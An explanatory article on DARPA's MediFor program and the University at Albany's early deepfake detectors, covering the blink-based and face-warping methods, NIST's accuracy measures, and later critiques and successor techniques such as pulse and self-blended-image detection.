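# DARPA MediFor's early deepfake detectors and its 2018 deepfake contest

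## How MediFor came to work on deepfakes

Media Forensics, or MediFor, was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research arm. It ran from 2016 until about 2020 and aimed to develop software that could automatically detect manipulated images and video. DARPA paid teams from universities and companies, which it calls performers, to do the research. In late 2017, a free tool appeared online that used a neural network to replace one person's face in a video with another's. People called the results deepfakes, and MediFor turned part of its effort to them. One of its performers, Siwei Lyu's group at the University at Albany, built two of the earliest detectors.

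### Origins, managers and cost

David Doermann, a computer scientist who joined DARPA in late 2013, started the program. In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) recalled that adversaries at the time were using manipulated media more and more often, and that the government's image analysts, though competent, could not keep up by hand. DARPA's summary of the program, *MediFor*, describes a playing field that "currently favors the manipulator" and forensic tools that each covered only part of the job. DARPA wanted a single platform that would detect a manipulation, give details of how someone had made it, and assess whether the image or video was still fit to use.

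DARPA issued its call for proposals on 29 September 2015, with replies due on 24 November, according to *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), a listing on the federal contract tracker HigherGov. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) gives 2016 as the year work began. Purdue University (2016) was one of the first participants to announce its funding, a four-year grant of $4.4 million for a team it led of seven universities in the United States, Italy and Brazil.

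Doermann managed MediFor until 2018, as the chairman noted when Doermann testified before the House Intelligence Committee (*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). David Gunning was in charge in the spring of 2018. Matt Turek had the job by about October and kept it for most of the rest of the program.

Sources differ on the cost. Futurism, citing a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation report, said DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics over two years. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), a budget paper from February 2018, gives lower figures: $19.1 million for fiscal year 2017, $28.9 million for 2018, and a request for $23 million for 2019, when the agency expected to move from development to testing. The first two years total about $48 million. Money from fiscal 2016, or for forensic work outside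 MediFor, might account for the difference. The budget figures seem the better guide to the cost of MediFor itself.

DARPA gave the job of measuring progress to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs technical evaluations in many fields. *2018 MediFor Challenge* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2019) says that NIST defined the tasks, chose the accuracy measures, built the test sets and scoring software, and compiled the final report. An outside examiner mattered because a team that designs its own test can easily, without meaning to, choose one that suits its method. *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2021 Workshop* (Lee, Guan and colleagues, 2021) adds that the people who made the fakes worked separately from those who built the detectors and recorded every edit with a "journaling" tool, so that NIST knew exactly what had happened to each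 test image.

### Three levels of evidence and one score

MediFor sorted the possible signs of manipulation into three levels. Verdoliva's review of the field, *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), calls them digital, physical and semantic integrity.

Digital integrity concerns the pixels. A camera's lens, sensor and compression software leave faint statistical patterns in a picture, and editing tends to disturb them. Physical integrity concerns the scene, where shadows should agree with the light source and reflections and perspective should be possible. To check semantic integrity, the analyst compares the picture with facts from other sources. BrandKnew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos*, a reprint of a WIRED article, gives the example of a video that supposedly shows a soccer game in Central Park at 2 pm on 9 October 2018. The sky in the video should match the weather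 records for that afternoon.

Software would then combine the findings from all three levels into an "integrity score" for the image or video. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* describes the score as a way to filter and rank media at scale, so that analysts could focus on the suspicious items. In early 2018 much of this was still a plan. DARPA listed methods for combining the output of several forensic tools among its tasks for that fiscal year, and left developing quantitative measures of integrity for the next.

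According to Verdoliva, skilled forgers had become increasingly good at avoiding physical errors, and detection methods that relied on digital evidence were by far the most common and were the state of the art. A new kind of fake that weakened the digital evidence was therefore a serious problem for the program.

### How the face swap of late 2017 worked

The public deepfake tool handled a video one frame at a time. Someone who wanted to put person B's face on person A's body first collected a few hundred or more pictures of each and trained a neural network on them. The software then took each frame of A's video through six steps:

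1. A face detector found the face and drew a box around it.
2. A second program located the face landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the outline of the jaw.
3. The software computed an affine warp (a scaling, rotation and shearing of the image) that moved these points to standard positions, and cut out an upright, centered square.
4. The network took this square and generated B's face with A's expression and pose. Its output had a fixed size, only 64 by 64 pixels in the first public version.
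5. The software reversed the warp, which stretched and turned the new face to fit the place where A's had been.
6. It blended the edge, usually by matching the skin color and blurring the boundary.

Finally, the software compressed the finished frames into a new video file.

Lyu's first two detectors each exploited a weakness in this procedure. The network could generate only what it had learned from its training pictures, and people seldom publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut, so the first detector relied on the lack of blinking. The second relied on traces left by step 5, which had to enlarge a small image a great deal to fit a close-up, where a face may be several hundred pixels wide.

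The network in step 4 was an autoencoder. An autoencoder has two halves: an encoder, which squeezes an image into a much shorter list of numbers (the code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. The deepfake tool had one encoder and two decoders. In training, pictures of A went through the shared encoder and then through decoder A, while pictures of B went through the same encoder and then through decoder B. For a picture x of person A, training reduced the average pixel difference between

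x and Decoder_A(Encoder(x)),

and it did the same for B with the other decoder. In practice the tool slightly distorted each input picture and required the network to restore the original, which made it harder for the network to get by with mere copying.

The software trained each decoder on only one person's face. To swap the faces after training, it took a frame x of person A and computed Decoder_B(Encoder(x)). This works because the encoder has to use one kind of code for both people. The code therefore comes to hold mainly what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the direction of the head, the shape of the mouth and the lighting, while each decoder holds the appearance of one person. If A's head is turned left and A's mouth is open, Decoder B draws B that way.

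A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also consists of two networks, but they stand in a different relation. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

averaged over real images x and generated images G(z), and adjusts G to decrease the second term. In plain words, the discriminator improves at telling real from fake and the generator improves at making fakes that the discriminator accepts. The basic deepfake autoencoder had no discriminator. It only had to match pixels, and a network that minimizes average pixel error tends to play safe and produce a slightly blurred face.

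Writers at the time, and for some years after, often called both kinds of network GANs. Doermann traced the whole change in media manipulation to a 2014 GAN paper without mentioning autoencoders, and Lee and colleagues still labeled a task "Deepfakes (GAN) Detection" in 2021. The confusion is understandable, since programmers soon released versions of the face-swap tool that added a discriminator to the autoencoder. But the difference matters in practice because a forger with a GAN can, at least in principle, replace the discriminator with a forensic detector and train the generator until the detector no longer works. Doermann gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning, that some of the mechanisms that create fakes also serve to cover them up.

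### Why the older digital cues struggled

Forensic researchers had spent some fifteen years studying digital traces, mostly in still images edited by hand. Sensor noise was one of the main traces. Cameras differ in the faint noise they add to a picture, so an object pasted in from another photograph may have noise that doesn't match the rest. A generated face comes from no camera, so the absence of camera noise is in principle a clue as well, and possibly a good one. But video compression discards this kind of fine, faint detail from the genuine parts of the frame as much as from the face. Even in still images, Verdoliva notes, the strength of the noise alone can easily mislead.

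Double compression was another standard cue. The JPEG format divides an image into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each. If a forger opens a JPEG, pastes something into it and saves it again, the untouched area has been rounded twice and shows characteristic traces of that, while the pasted area does not. A face swap leaves a frame in roughly this condition. But video formats are far more complicated than JPEG. They predict most blocks from neighboring frames, store only the corrections, and vary the amount of rounding as they go. Verdoliva considers compression evidence possible but "much more difficult" to use in video, and the early video methods in that review looked for missing frames, which a face swap does not produce. Video sites also compress every upload again, genuine or fake, so double compression alone proves very little about a video found online.

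A third approach searches the web for the source of a pasted object. It finds nothing for a newly generated face, but it may still find the original video into which the forger put that face, as it often did for the celebrity deepfakes of 2018. Verdoliva points out that a forger can prevent this by filming a new video with a cooperative actor.

In June 2019 Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee that "point solutions" could still identify deepfakes reliably, but only because deepfake makers had concentrated on deceiving the eye and had not yet tried to hide the traces. Such solutions detected particular flaws in particular tools. DARPA was increasingly dissatisfied with that kind of evidence. When it announced MediFor's successor in August 2019, it described purely statistical methods as "quickly becoming insufficient", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts SemaFor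 presolicitation*.

### When the program turned

Documents allow a rough date for MediFor's turn to fakes made by neural networks. In NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2018*, a web page that dates from 5 July 2017, the institute set out its plan for the following year's evaluation. It expected five tasks:

- detecting manipulated images and marking the altered region;
- detecting whether part of one image had gone into another;
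- finding, among millions of images, those that had contributed to a given one;
- reconstructing the order in which related images had come from each other;
- detecting manipulated video.

NIST did not mention GANs on its page, but it did promise separate tests for particular types of manipulation, which left room to add one for GANs. Its 2018 evaluation, known as MFC18, included a GAN challenge with both images and videos.

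NIST's evaluation began to cover GANs sometime between July 2017 and the spring of 2018. According to the budget paper of February 2018, DARPA planned to extend its methods to "synthetic media created using generative adversarial techniques" in fiscal year 2018, which had begun in October 2017.

The deepfakes of late 2017 probably had a good deal to do with this work, at least the video part, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The budget paper refers to adversarial techniques in general, not to face swaps, and GANs had been improving since 2014, so DARPA may well have planned some work on them before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee that the program's designers had expected manipulation technology to evolve, but not so fast, which is consistent with either explanation.

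### How NIST measured accuracy

A detector normally scores how suspicious each video is, and the user chooses a threshold above which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos. Lee and colleagues describe two measures that NIST used to handle this trade-off.

Suppose a test contains 5 fakes and 20 genuine videos. The detector gives the fakes scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Three of the genuine videos get 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and the other 17 score below 0.30.

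The detection rate at 5% false alarms, which NIST calls CDR, is the share of fakes caught when the threshold wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. Here, that is one of the 20 genuine videos. A threshold just above 0.65 flags one genuine video (the one at 0.80) and three of the five fakes, so the detection rate is 60%.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine videos flagged as the threshold falls. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 5 fakes and 20 genuine videos, which make 100 pairs. The two highest-scoring fakes score higher than all 20 genuine videos, and the other three score higher than 19, 18 and 17 of them.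 The fake therefore scores higher in 94 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94.

So a detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still miss two fakes in five at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is high for the mass screening DARPA had in mind. Among a million videos of which 100 are fake, this detector would catch about 60 fakes and also flag roughly 50,000 genuine videos.

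## Detecting deepfakes by missing eye blinks

Early in 2018, Siwei Lyu's group at Albany was making its own deepfakes to study them. Lyu thought the faces looked wrong but could not say why. Weeks later, according to a WIRED article reprinted by Brandknew, he remembered childhood staring contests and realized that the people in the videos hardly ever blinked. *In Ictu Oculi* ("in the blink of an eye"), a preprint from that June, describes a detector based on this observation (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018). A University at Albany press release, *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018), names MediFor as the sponsor. The developers later called it the first deepfake detection method in Scientific American's *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*.

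### Why the faces did not blink

Early deepfakes rarely blinked because the pictures used to train them rarely showed closed eyes. A blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, and Li and colleagues estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching one. Someone who blinks 17 times a minute, for a quarter of a second each time, has closed or closing eyes about 7% of the time, which is close to that estimate. The share is even lower among pictures that people choose to post.

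A decoder trained on such pictures has few examples of that person's closed eyes, so it tends to draw open eyes even when the person in the original video blinks. In the Albany fakes, the generated face filled a polygon from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth, so it also hid the original eyelids.

### How the detector read the eyes

Much like the face-swap software, the detector first finds the face in each frame and aligns it to a standard position and size, because a nod could otherwise be mistaken for an eyelid movement. It then crops each eye using the rectangle around the eye's landmarks, enlarged 1.25 times horizontally and 1.75 times vertically to keep the whole eye inside the crop.

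Each crop goes into VGG16, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which was the standard type of image classifier at the time. A CNN passes small learned filters over a picture in successive layers, with early layers responding to edges and later ones to larger shapes. VGG16 normally outputs the name of the object in the picture, but Li and colleagues removed its last two layers, so it instead outputs a list of numbers describing the eye.

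A CNN handles one frame at a time, and some single frames are ambiguous, especially when the face is small. The next stage therefore has a memory. It is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which works through the frames in order and carries a set of stored numbers from each frame to the next. At every frame it computes three sets of "gates", which are factors between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each stored number to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on. In short,

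new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information.

Suppose an LSTM stores the number 0.8 after a blink. If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is −0.2, the stored number becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.62, so the LSTM keeps most of its record of the blink in the next frame. The numbers stored in real LSTMs are seldom this easy to interpret. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a probability that the eye is closed, and the eye counts as closed if that probability is above 0.5.

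Li and colleagues give two examples from a video of Donald Trump that the CNN alone had trouble with but the full model got right. In one, a blink had just ended, and in the other, the eye had shown no sign of closing over the preceding frames, so in both cases the eye was probably open.

The group first trained the CNN to separate open from closed eyes in still pictures, mainly using a public set of 1,193 closed-eye and 1,232 open-eye images. The group then froze the CNN and trained the LSTM on runs of 10 to 20 frames, each containing at least one blink.

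### A simpler method for comparison

As a baseline Li and colleagues used the eye aspect ratio, which Soukupová and Čech had proposed in 2016. It needs only six landmarks: the two corners of the eye (p1 and p4), two points on the upper lid (p2 and p3) and the two points below them on the lower lid (p6 and p5). The ratio is

(|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 |p1 − p4|),

where the bars stand for the distance between two points. It is the average height of the eye opening divided by its width. Take an eye 30 pixels wide. If the lids are 9 pixels apart at both places, the ratio is 18/60, or 0.30. If the gaps shrink to 2 pixels and 1 pixel, it is 3/60, or 0.05.

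The method is fast, but it depends entirely on accurate landmarks. In a smaller face, the same eye might be 10 pixels wide, with the open lids 3 pixels apart. If the landmark software makes both gaps between the lids 2 pixels too small, the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the open eye looks nearly shut.

### What the accuracy figures measured

The group downloaded 50 genuine videos of about 30 seconds, each showing a different person who blinked at least once, and labeled the state of both eyes in every frame. It trained the eye reader on 40 of the videos and tested it on the other ten. On the test videos, the full model had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the CNN alone and 0.79 for the eye aspect ratio.

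These figures measure how well each method told closed eyes from open ones. They do not measure accuracy at detecting deepfakes, because none of the ten videos was a deepfake. The videos contained only 32 blinks, too few to make much of the difference between 0.98 and 0.99. By this measure, the CNN alone did almost as well as the other neural network, and both did much better than the eye aspect ratio.

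Other researchers could not easily repeat the test. Li and colleagues offered the videos for download in their preprint, but they explain on their code page that copyright kept them from publishing the collection, and they supply only samples.

### Blink rates in whole videos

The June preprint mentions 49 deepfakes that the group made but gives no overall result for them. Li and colleagues reported one in the version they presented at a forensics workshop in December 2018. They ran the detector on 49 genuine clips, mostly from interviews and presentations, and the 49 fakes made from them. The clips averaged ten seconds. The detector counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the genuine clips and 3.4 in the fakes. They took 10 blinks a minute as the normal human rate and reported that every fake fell below it. This agrees with Lyu's statement in Wired UK's *AIs created our fake video dystopia but now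 they could help* (2018) that the detector had identified all the fakes.

The method detected all 49 fakes, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because the paper does not give the number of genuine clips that fell below the line. The genuine clips' average of 34.1 blinks a minute suggests that few did. However, the people in them were talkative, and a ten-second clip contains few blinks to count. One blink in ten seconds is 6 a minute, which is below the line, while two are 12 a minute, which is above it. The fakes averaged 3.4 blinks a minute, or about 28 blinks in total across 49 ten-second clips, so perhaps half the fakes did show a blink. Some of those blinks may have been misreadings. The group counted any peak above 0.5 that lasted fewer than seven frames as a blink, so a single misread frame was enough to add 6 blinks a minute to a clip's rate.

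The cutoff of 10 blinks a minute is hard to justify. Li and colleagues cite a medical study for it, *Analysis of blink rate patterns in normal subjects* (Bentivoglio, Bressman and colleagues, 1997), but that study does not report an average of 10 in any condition. Bentivoglio and colleagues filmed 150 healthy volunteers and found a mean of 17 blinks a minute at rest, 26 in conversation and 4.5 while reading. Li and colleagues quote these figures in their preprint, mistakenly giving the last as 4.5 a second, and remark that many politicians are probably reading when filmed. The workshop version omits this remark.

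How much this matters depends on the length of the clip. The table below is an illustration, calculated by assuming that blinks occur independently at a steady average rate. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−rate × time). At 17 blinks a minute, an 11-second clip should contain 3.1 blinks on average, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−3.1), or about 4%.

| Activity | Blinks per minute | Chance of no blink in 11 seconds | Chance of one at most (below the 10-a-minute line) |
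|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 26 | 1% | 5% |
| Rest | 17 | 4% | 18% |
| Reading | 4.5 | 44% | 80% |

Real blinks are probably more evenly spaced than this, which would make long gaps rarer, but people vary a lot, and those who blink little would trigger false alarms repeatedly. If the 32 blinks were the only ones in the group's ten test videos, each about half a minute long, the real people in them blinked roughly six times a minute, which is below the threshold. The detector looks usable on long, unscripted interviews, but a short clip of a politician reading a speech is close to the worst case for it and is also an obvious target for a forger.

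### Fakes that blink

At the end of the preprint, Li and colleagues warned that blinking was "a relatively easy cue" and that skilled forgers could produce realistic blinks with editing, better models or more training data. They suggested that a later detector should also look for blinking that was too fast or too frequent.

In *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, Lyu wrote that the simplest ways for a forger to fix the missing blinks were to add pictures with closed eyes to the training set or to train on video. Neither required a new technique. A minute of video has 1,800 frames at the usual rate, and a person who blinks 17 times in that minute supplies about 130 frames with closed or closing eyes.

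Brandknew reports that a few weeks after the preprint appeared, the group received anonymous emails with links to YouTube deepfakes in which the faces blinked more normally. The senders may have changed their methods in response, or they may have had better training material. Blinking fakes were already in circulation, including BuzzFeed's well-known April 2018 fake of Barack Obama, as Wired UK points out.

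Lyu told WIRED that the detector was meant to make forgery "more difficult, more time-consuming", and did not present it as a lasting solution. In 2019 Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had adapted. The method was therefore useful for about a year at most, and probably a few weeks, against a forger who knew about it.

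### Blinking in current generators

Newer generators routinely learn from video. Sundararaman, Adishesha and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, Mirage, in *Seeing Voices*. It turns a sound recording into video of a person talking. They trained it on footage of people speaking, which shows them blinking, whereas the photographs used to train early deepfake models seldom showed closed eyes.

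Other developers build blinking into their systems or measure how realistic it is. *TalkingEyes* (2025), a system for animating the eyes of 3D faces, picks each blink rate at random from a distribution measured in real videos, with a mean of 40.1 blinks a minute. A rule that flags low rates would pass nearly all of its output. *REALM* (2026), which generates the face of someone listening, compares its blinks with those in real recordings. The generated blinks lasted 274 milliseconds on average, and the real ones lasted 292. The blink rate was less accurate, with an error of 7.4 blinks a minute.

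Blinking still provides a little evidence of whether a video is fake. In *Physiological and morphometric biomarkers for synthetic media detection* (May 2026), blink rates and the intervals between blinks were abnormal in 39% of deepfakes and 15% of authentic videos, so an abnormal result is 2.6 times as likely for a deepfake as for an authentic video. If half the videos in a collection are fake, about 72% of those flagged will be fake. If only 1% are fake, under 3% of those flagged will be. Blinking could therefore help an analyst decide which videos to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a video is fake.

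### From blinks to pulse

Li and colleagues named breathing and pulse as signals to try next, and pulse has since attracted the most work. Each heartbeat sends blood into the face and changes the skin's color very slightly. Software can recover the rhythm from ordinary video, a technique called remote photoplethysmography. Researchers hoped that generated faces would lack this pulse signal.

That is only partly true, at least for face swaps. In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) made 594 face swaps and 594 "motion transfers" from 198 recordings of 81 people, taken while a contact sensor measured their pulse. In a motion transfer, software animates a person's face with movements from another video. The heart rate recovered from the genuine videos was off by an average of 3.1 beats a minute, compared with 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfers. A face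 swap follows the original video frame by frame, and some of the original person's pulse evidently comes through.

The same experiment also tested a detector that used only visible behavior, namely gaze, head pose and facial movements, including blinks. It had an AUC of 0.93 on motion transfers but only 0.51, about chance, on face swaps. A good face swap now copies the original's blinks along with its other movements, so this kind of fake no longer has the flaw that Lyu noticed in 2018.

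A detector built on pulse features did much better on the face swaps, with an AUC of 0.89. It is less clear whether it was detecting a disturbed pulse. Yang and colleagues measured directly how far each recovered pulse departed from the sensor's record, and that difference separated genuine videos from face swaps with an AUC of only 0.66. The detector's network may have combined subtler features of the pulse or picked up something else in the video.

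*Pulse or Provenance?*, a 2026 paper by Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi, gives good reason to suspect that many pulse detectors respond to something other than a pulse. The experiments used Celeb-DF++, a dataset that Lyu helped build, which covers 22 forgery methods. On fakes that animate a still photograph to match speech, a crude measure of color change in the face reached an AUC of 0.998, while a purpose-built pulse extractor reached 0.87. The crude measure worked just as well on the background, which has no pulse. Most of the useful signal was flicker faster than any heartbeat. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that the detector passed as genuine only from 2.0% to 2.5%.

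The purpose-built extractor scored 0.51 on face swaps, far below the result of Yang and colleagues. They used a different extractor and recordings made for measuring pulse, so the two experiments do not strictly contradict each other. But Yang and colleagues report no test on the background, the check that exposed the problem in the other case.

Harraq also tested detectors based on the crude color measure with genuine videos from a different research collection, FaceForensics++, and the detectors labeled more than 99% of the videos fake. They had largely learned to recognize where a video came from, so anyone who used one on unfamiliar footage would get false alarms on nearly every genuine video.

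## Detecting deepfakes by the traces of face warping

In November 2018, five months after the blinking preprint, Li and Lyu of the Albany group described a detector that relies on a mismatch in sharpness between the face and its surroundings, rather than on how the face behaves. In *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* (2018), they traced this mismatch to the warping step of the face swap, which stretches a small generated face to fit the frame.

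Suppose the face in a video is 200 pixels wide. A generated face 64 pixels wide must be enlarged about threefold to cover it. Enlargement fills the gaps with averages of neighboring pixels and adds no detail, so the swapped skin is softer than the hair, ears and neck, which come straight from the camera. A 128-pixel face needs enlarging only 1.6 times. A 256-pixel face must be shrunk, which leaves little or no softness to detect.

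Forensic researchers already had many methods for detecting enlarged or rotated images. Most were designed to estimate the exact transformation from the whole picture, and compression interfered with them. Li and Lyu had an easier problem because they could compare the face with the untouched part of the frame.

The paper acknowledges funding from Microsoft, Google and DARPA. It does not name MediFor, but the DARPA contract number, FA8750-16-C-0166, indicates that the contract was awarded in fiscal year 2016, when the program was starting.

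### Training without deepfakes

The obvious way to train a detector is to show it real videos and deepfakes. But training a single deepfake model took about 72 hours on a graphics card, and a detector trained on its output might learn the quirks of that one model. Li and Lyu avoided both problems by using no deepfakes at all. They collected 24,442 photographs of faces from the internet and wrote a program that damages a photograph in roughly the way a face swap would:

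1. It finds the face and computes the warp that would align it, as the face-swap software does.
2. It aligns the face at several sizes and picks one at random.
3. It applies a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 5-by-5 block around it.
4. It reverses the warp and puts the softened face back into the photograph.

Because the size in step 2 is random, the network trains on faces with anything from a slight to a severe loss of detail. If the program shrinks a 200-pixel face to 64 pixels, the 5-pixel blur covers about 16 pixels of the original, compared with 5 at full size.

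Deepfake tools also differ in how they trim the new face, so the program sometimes kept the whole warped square and sometimes only a polygon from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth. It varied the brightness, contrast and sharpness of both damaged and undamaged pictures. It made the fakes during training, damaging a random half of each batch of 64 photographs. The same photograph could be "real" in one round and "fake" in another, so memorizing people or backgrounds would not help the network.

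The crop fed to the CNN has to include some of the area around the face, because soft skin alone is weak evidence of a deepfake. Makeup, poor focus and compression also produce it. The program draws a rectangle around the facial landmarks, excluding those on the jawline, and extends it by a random margin of up to a fifth of its height at the top and bottom and an eighth of its width at each side. For a test image, the detector takes ten such crops and averages their scores.

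To score a video, the method averages the highest third of its frame scores. Li and Lyu chose this because changes in lighting, head movements and objects in front of the face make some frames hard to judge. If only 40% of a fake's frames show the traces and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1, a plain average gives 0.42 but the top third averages 0.9. However, a genuine video also gets a high score if a third of its frames happen to look suspicious.

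### Results on the early test sets

Li and Lyu tested the detector on two collections. UADFV consists of the 49 fakes from the blinking study and the 49 genuine videos they were made from. Korshunov and Marcel (2018) created DeepfakeTIMIT for *DeepFakes* to find out whether face swaps could fool face recognition systems. It has 640 fakes of 32 people, made with a version of the face-swap tool that includes a discriminator. The network generated faces of 64 by 64 pixels for half of the fakes and 128 by 128 for the other half.

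They trained four CNNs: VGG16, which the blink detector also used, and three sizes of ResNet, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Network | UADFV, by frame | UADFV, by video | DeepfakeTIMIT, 64 pixels, by frame | DeepfakeTIMIT, 128 pixels, by frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| ResNet50 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
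| ResNet101 | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.869 |
| ResNet152 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.912 |

Unlike the blink detector's 0.99, these figures measure how well the method tells deepfakes from genuine videos. The differences among the ResNets on whole videos mean little. UADFV has 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of a fake and a genuine video, and ResNet50 ranked about 31 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 22 for ResNet101.

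Li and Lyu attribute the wide gap between VGG16 and the ResNets to the shortcuts. They may be right, but the ResNets were also pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while VGG16 was trained from scratch. That pretraining could explain much of the gap.

The two halves of DeepfakeTIMIT use the same people and original videos and differ mainly in the size of the generated face, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. All four networks did worse on the larger faces, and VGG16 fell nearly to chance. ResNet50's share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15. The detector evidently depended a good deal on low resolution, which was the easiest flaw for a forger to fix.

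Even so, it held up better than competing detectors. Meso-4, a small network trained on actual deepfakes, fell from 0.878 to 0.684 on the same two sets. Larger faces made deepfakes harder to detect in general, not only by this cue.

### The head-pose detector and the trouble with UADFV

*Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* (Yang, Li and Lyu, 2018), from the same month, used a different cue. A face swap replaces only the middle of the face, so the eyes and nose belong to the generated face and the jawline to the original. The software estimated the head's position and direction once from the central landmarks and once from the whole face, and a simple classifier used the difference to detect fakes. Trained on 35 of UADFV's 49 pairs of videos, it reached an AUC of 0.890 by frame and 0.974 by video on the other 14. The warping detector scored somewhat higher on all 49 pairs, with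 0.974 by frame and 0.987 by video. On 493 images from MediFor's GAN challenge, the head-pose detector reached an AUC of 0.843. Li and Lyu suggested that the mismatch in pose may be hard to detect when a face looks straight at the camera.

The head-pose result did not hold up when Lutz and Bassett (2021) re-examined it in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*. They pointed out that every fake in UADFV has the face of the actor Nicolas Cage. When they gave the detector only authentic pictures, it reliably labeled the ones of Cage as fake. They also found that in 96% of the training frames at least one of the two pose estimates was reversed, as if the camera had seen the face through the back of the head. Fakes were much more likely to have only one estimate reversed. Correcting this error cut the AUC on UADFV from about 0.98 to 0.88, and on four newer datasets the original model's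 AUC was between 0.46 and 0.54.

The warping detector cannot have made the same mistake about Cage, because its training data included no UADFV videos. This is an advantage of training on altered photographs. But the test was still narrow, because its 49 short fakes all used one person's face and were made with one tool.

### The group's own retest

A year later the Albany group built a harder test. In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued that the fakes in existing datasets had obvious flaws, such as visible seams and mismatched colors, and looked much worse than those circulating online. A high score on those datasets might therefore be a poor guide to performance in practice. Their new dataset has 590 genuine YouTube clips of 59 celebrities and 5,639 fakes. They enlarged the generated face to 256 by 256 pixels, matched its color to the original, hid the edges better and reduced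 the flicker between frames.

The group then ran its own detectors and several others on seven test sets. These detectors included DSP-FWA, an improved warping detector with an added component that better handles faces of different sizes. The table gives some of the AUCs, all calculated per frame. For FaceForensics++, it covers only the deepfakes.

| Detector | UADFV | DeepfakeTIMIT, 128 pixels | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
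|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (ResNet50) | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.569 |
| Improved warping (DSP-FWA) | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.930 | 0.646 |
| Head pose | 0.890 | 0.532 | 0.473 | 0.546 |

On Celeb-DF the original warping detector was only a little better than guessing. The group had fixed several flaws at once, so the result does not show how much of the loss came from resolution alone. Other methods also did poorly. No detector scored above 0.655 on Celeb-DF, though DSP-FWA averaged 0.874 over the seven sets, the highest of all the detectors.

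Both detectors did worse on compressed video. Li and Lyu had named compression in 2018 as the first thing to examine next, and Li and colleagues now tested it by heavily compressing the Celeb-DF videos. The original detector's score fell from 0.569 to 0.522, and the improved one's fell from 0.646 to 0.472, slightly below chance. A likely reason is that compression also removes fine detail from the surroundings, so the face no longer looks softer than they do.

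### Simulating the seam instead of the blur

The detector soon became obsolete, but other researchers kept Li and Lyu's idea of training on fakes made from genuine pictures. They changed the flaw that these fakes simulated.

*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) describes a detector that looks for the boundary where two images were blended, because the blending step remains however good the generated face becomes. Its training fakes combined the faces of two real people with similar facial landmarks, so it too could learn without deepfakes.

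Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, write that the Albany method reproduced the quality gap by blurring, but failed on newer test sets because deepfakes had improved. They also saw a weakness in blending photographs of two people. Some pairs match badly, and a network learns little from fakes that are so easy to spot, so they blended a photograph with itself instead.

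Their program makes two copies of a picture and slightly changes the color, brightness or sharpness of one of them. It also resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face. It then draws a mask M over the face, with random distortions and soft edges, and computes each pixel as

M × (face copy) + (1 − M) ×.

M ranges from 0 outside the face to up to 1 inside it. If M is 0.5 at a pixel near the edge, a value of 120 in the face copy and 140 in the background copy gives 130. The finished picture shows the same person with the same expression, and the only signs of forgery are slight inconsistencies between the face and the rest of the picture. A network trained to detect these should also detect the cruder ones in actual deepfakes.

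Shiohara and Yamasaki reported a video-level AUC of 0.932 on Celeb-DF, and quoted 0.693 from earlier work for DSP-FWA, the warping detector. Their method scored lower on Celeb-DF in later tests, with 0.794 in *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and 0.862 in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026). Choices such as how to crop the face and prepare the video probably account for some of the spread. All three of the method's scores are far above DSP-FWA's.

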